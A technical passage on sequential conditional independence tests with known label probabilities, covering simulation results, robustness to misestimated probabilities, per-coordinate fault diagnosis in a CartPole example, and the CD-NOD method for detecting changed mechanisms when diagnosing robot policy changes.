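If the label doesn't matter, the real and dummy labels are interchangeable, so W is zero on average. Averaging W over several dummy labels reduces the randomness. In simulations, this raised the test's power by up to about 20 percentage points.

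Both tests also allow the label probabilities to depend on the past, as Grünwald and colleagues note for their version. The engineers can therefore use either test with a policy that learns from its own steps, as long as they know its action probabilities at each step.

### How the tests did in simulations

Grünwald and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome that followed a logistic regression, in 800 runs of up to 2,000 observations each. At the 5% level, their test falsely rejected in 4.4% of runs, even though it checked for a rejection after every observation. Two standard methods that check the data 20 times falsely rejected in 7.0% and 6.0% of runs. To reach a given power, the new test needs a larger maximum sample than the ordinary conditional randomisation test. But it often stops early, so its average sample size was no larger and sometimes smaller.

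They also tried a sequential test that doesn't use the label probabilities and is similar to the repaired likelihood ratio described earlier. It falsely rejected in only 0.4% of runs and needed far more data to detect a real effect, so knowing the label probabilities helps a lot.

Shaer and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with 20 input variables. Their test kept false rejections below 5% at every sample size. It had less power than the ordinary conditional randomisation test in small samples, but about the same beyond 1,000 observations. At every sample size, it had more power than the ordinary test with a general correction for repeated checks.

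In a comparison with 100 simulated datasets per setting, Grünwald and colleagues' test had more power when the outcome followed a linear model, and Shaer and colleagues' had more when the label variable interacted with other inputs in a complicated way. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*. Evidence grows fastest on average with Grünwald and colleagues' test if h is the true distribution of the outcome, but in practice the tester has to estimate h. Shaer and colleagues' test loses some power by reducing each step to a comparison of two prediction errors, but errors in estimating h can reduce power more. Since a robot's next state is usually hard to model in full, Shaer and colleagues' test may be the better default.

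In all these simulations the observations were independent. The guarantee against false rejections carries over to trajectories, but the figures for power may not.

### When the label probabilities are wrong

If the tester has to estimate the policies, the label probabilities will be slightly wrong. Grünwald and colleagues show that the false rejection rate over N steps is then at most α plus the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all N labels. This bound can be large. If the assumed probability is 0.50 at every step and the true one is 0.52, the distance over 1,000 steps is about 0.47, so with α = 0.05 the bound is about 52%.

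The bound describes the worst possible choice of h, and the test did much better in simulations. When Grünwald and colleagues estimated the distribution from a separate sample of only 50 observations, their test rejected in fewer than 5% of runs. However, that distribution was normal and easy to estimate. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) proposes a test for cases where the tester has to estimate the distributions as the data come in.

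### Which part of the transition law changed?

Testing each coordinate of the next state separately, with its own conditioning set, can narrow down the cause. In the CartPole simulation, for example, three faults would have these effects on the recorded data:

| Fault | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker motor | Same | Changed | Same | Changed |
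| Cart velocity sensor reads 10% too high | Changed | Changed | Same | Same |
| Angle sensor is off by a fixed amount | Same | Changed | Same | Changed |

Only the faulty velocity sensor produces data in which the cart moves less far than its recorded velocity implies. The weaker motor and the faulty angle sensor affect the same two coordinates, but the engineer can distinguish them by testing left and right pushes separately. The weaker motor shifts the next velocity in opposite directions for the two pushes, whereas the faulty angle sensor shifts it in the same direction for both.

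Tests by region work similarly. If slips increased in only one aisle, a puddle is more likely than a worn wheel, which would affect every aisle. Four coordinates and ten regions make 40 tests, so with a Bonferroni correction each test is run at a level of 0.125%. The engineer can also use half the data to find the most suspicious region and the other half to test it. A coordinate that passes its test may still have changed.

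### Time as a variable

Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Nonstationary/Heterogeneous Data*, developed a method called CD-NOD that looks for changed mechanisms across a whole system. It adds the date or the regime label to the data as an extra variable C, which stands in for whatever changed between regimes. The part that finds the changes has three steps:

1. Draw a graph with an edge between every pair of variables, including C.
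2. For each variable, remove its edge to C if the two are independent given some set of the other variables.
3. Remove the edge between two other variables if they are independent given some set of the remaining variables, which may include C.

If a variable is still connected to C, its mechanism has changed. In a transition model, an edge from C to the action would indicate a new policy, and an edge from C to a coordinate of the next state would indicate a change in that coordinate's law. The 2017 method covers only relations within the same moment, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues extend it to effects of the past on the present in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019). They also estimate a curve showing how a mechanism changed over time. For a robot, a jump on the day of the update would suggest a different cause from a slow rise over several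 months.

In simulations with six variables, CD-NOD found the four whose mechanisms changed. It also produced fewer false edges than a standard method that ignores time. When the mechanisms of two connected variables had both changed, it identified which variable caused the other in 93.2% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to scans of six brain regions in one person, analysing each of ten days separately. They counted a connection as false if the two regions had no anatomical link. Including time reduced the false positive rate from 62.9% to 17.1%, though they couldn't measure how many real connections the method missed. In data on breast tumours, where C was the diagnosis, only 11 of 30 cell features remained connected to C. A classifier using only those 11 had an error of 2.5%, about the same as with all 30.

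CD-NOD removes the edge between a variable and C as soon as it finds any conditioning set that makes them independent, so it would miss the change in the earlier example, where a more cautious policy exactly offsets a worse floor. For a transition model, it is safer to condition on the full state and action.

The method also assumes that any hidden common cause is a smooth function of time or the regime, so that it has a single value at each moment or in each regime. Unrecorded wetness that varies from step to step violates this assumption, and a new route through wet floor could lead the method to link C to slipping even if the floor hasn't changed. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) adds that CD-NOD can't represent causal links that appear or disappear over time. CD-NOD can therefore suggest where to look, but it doesn't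 replace the experiments with two policies.

### From patterns of results to explanations

The table combines the three designs after an initial rejection. "Same" means that any difference is within a tolerance chosen beforehand.

| Old policy, before and after | Old and new policy, assigned by episode | Old and new policy, assigned by step | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | A changed mechanism; hidden conditions that changed for everyone, such as the weather; a logging change on all robots; reactions to the new policy that also affect old-policy robots |
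| Same | Different | Same | Hidden state that depends on earlier actions; reactions that build up during an episode |
| Same | Different | Different | Immediate reactions to the software; a log that omits or distorts part of the action; a policy that uses unrecorded inputs |
| Changed | Different | Same or different | More than one cause; a new policy that also changes conditions for old-policy robots |
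| Same | Same | Different | Side effects of switching policies within an episode; wrong label probabilities |
| Same | Same | Same | A false alarm in the original test; a temporary change that has ended |
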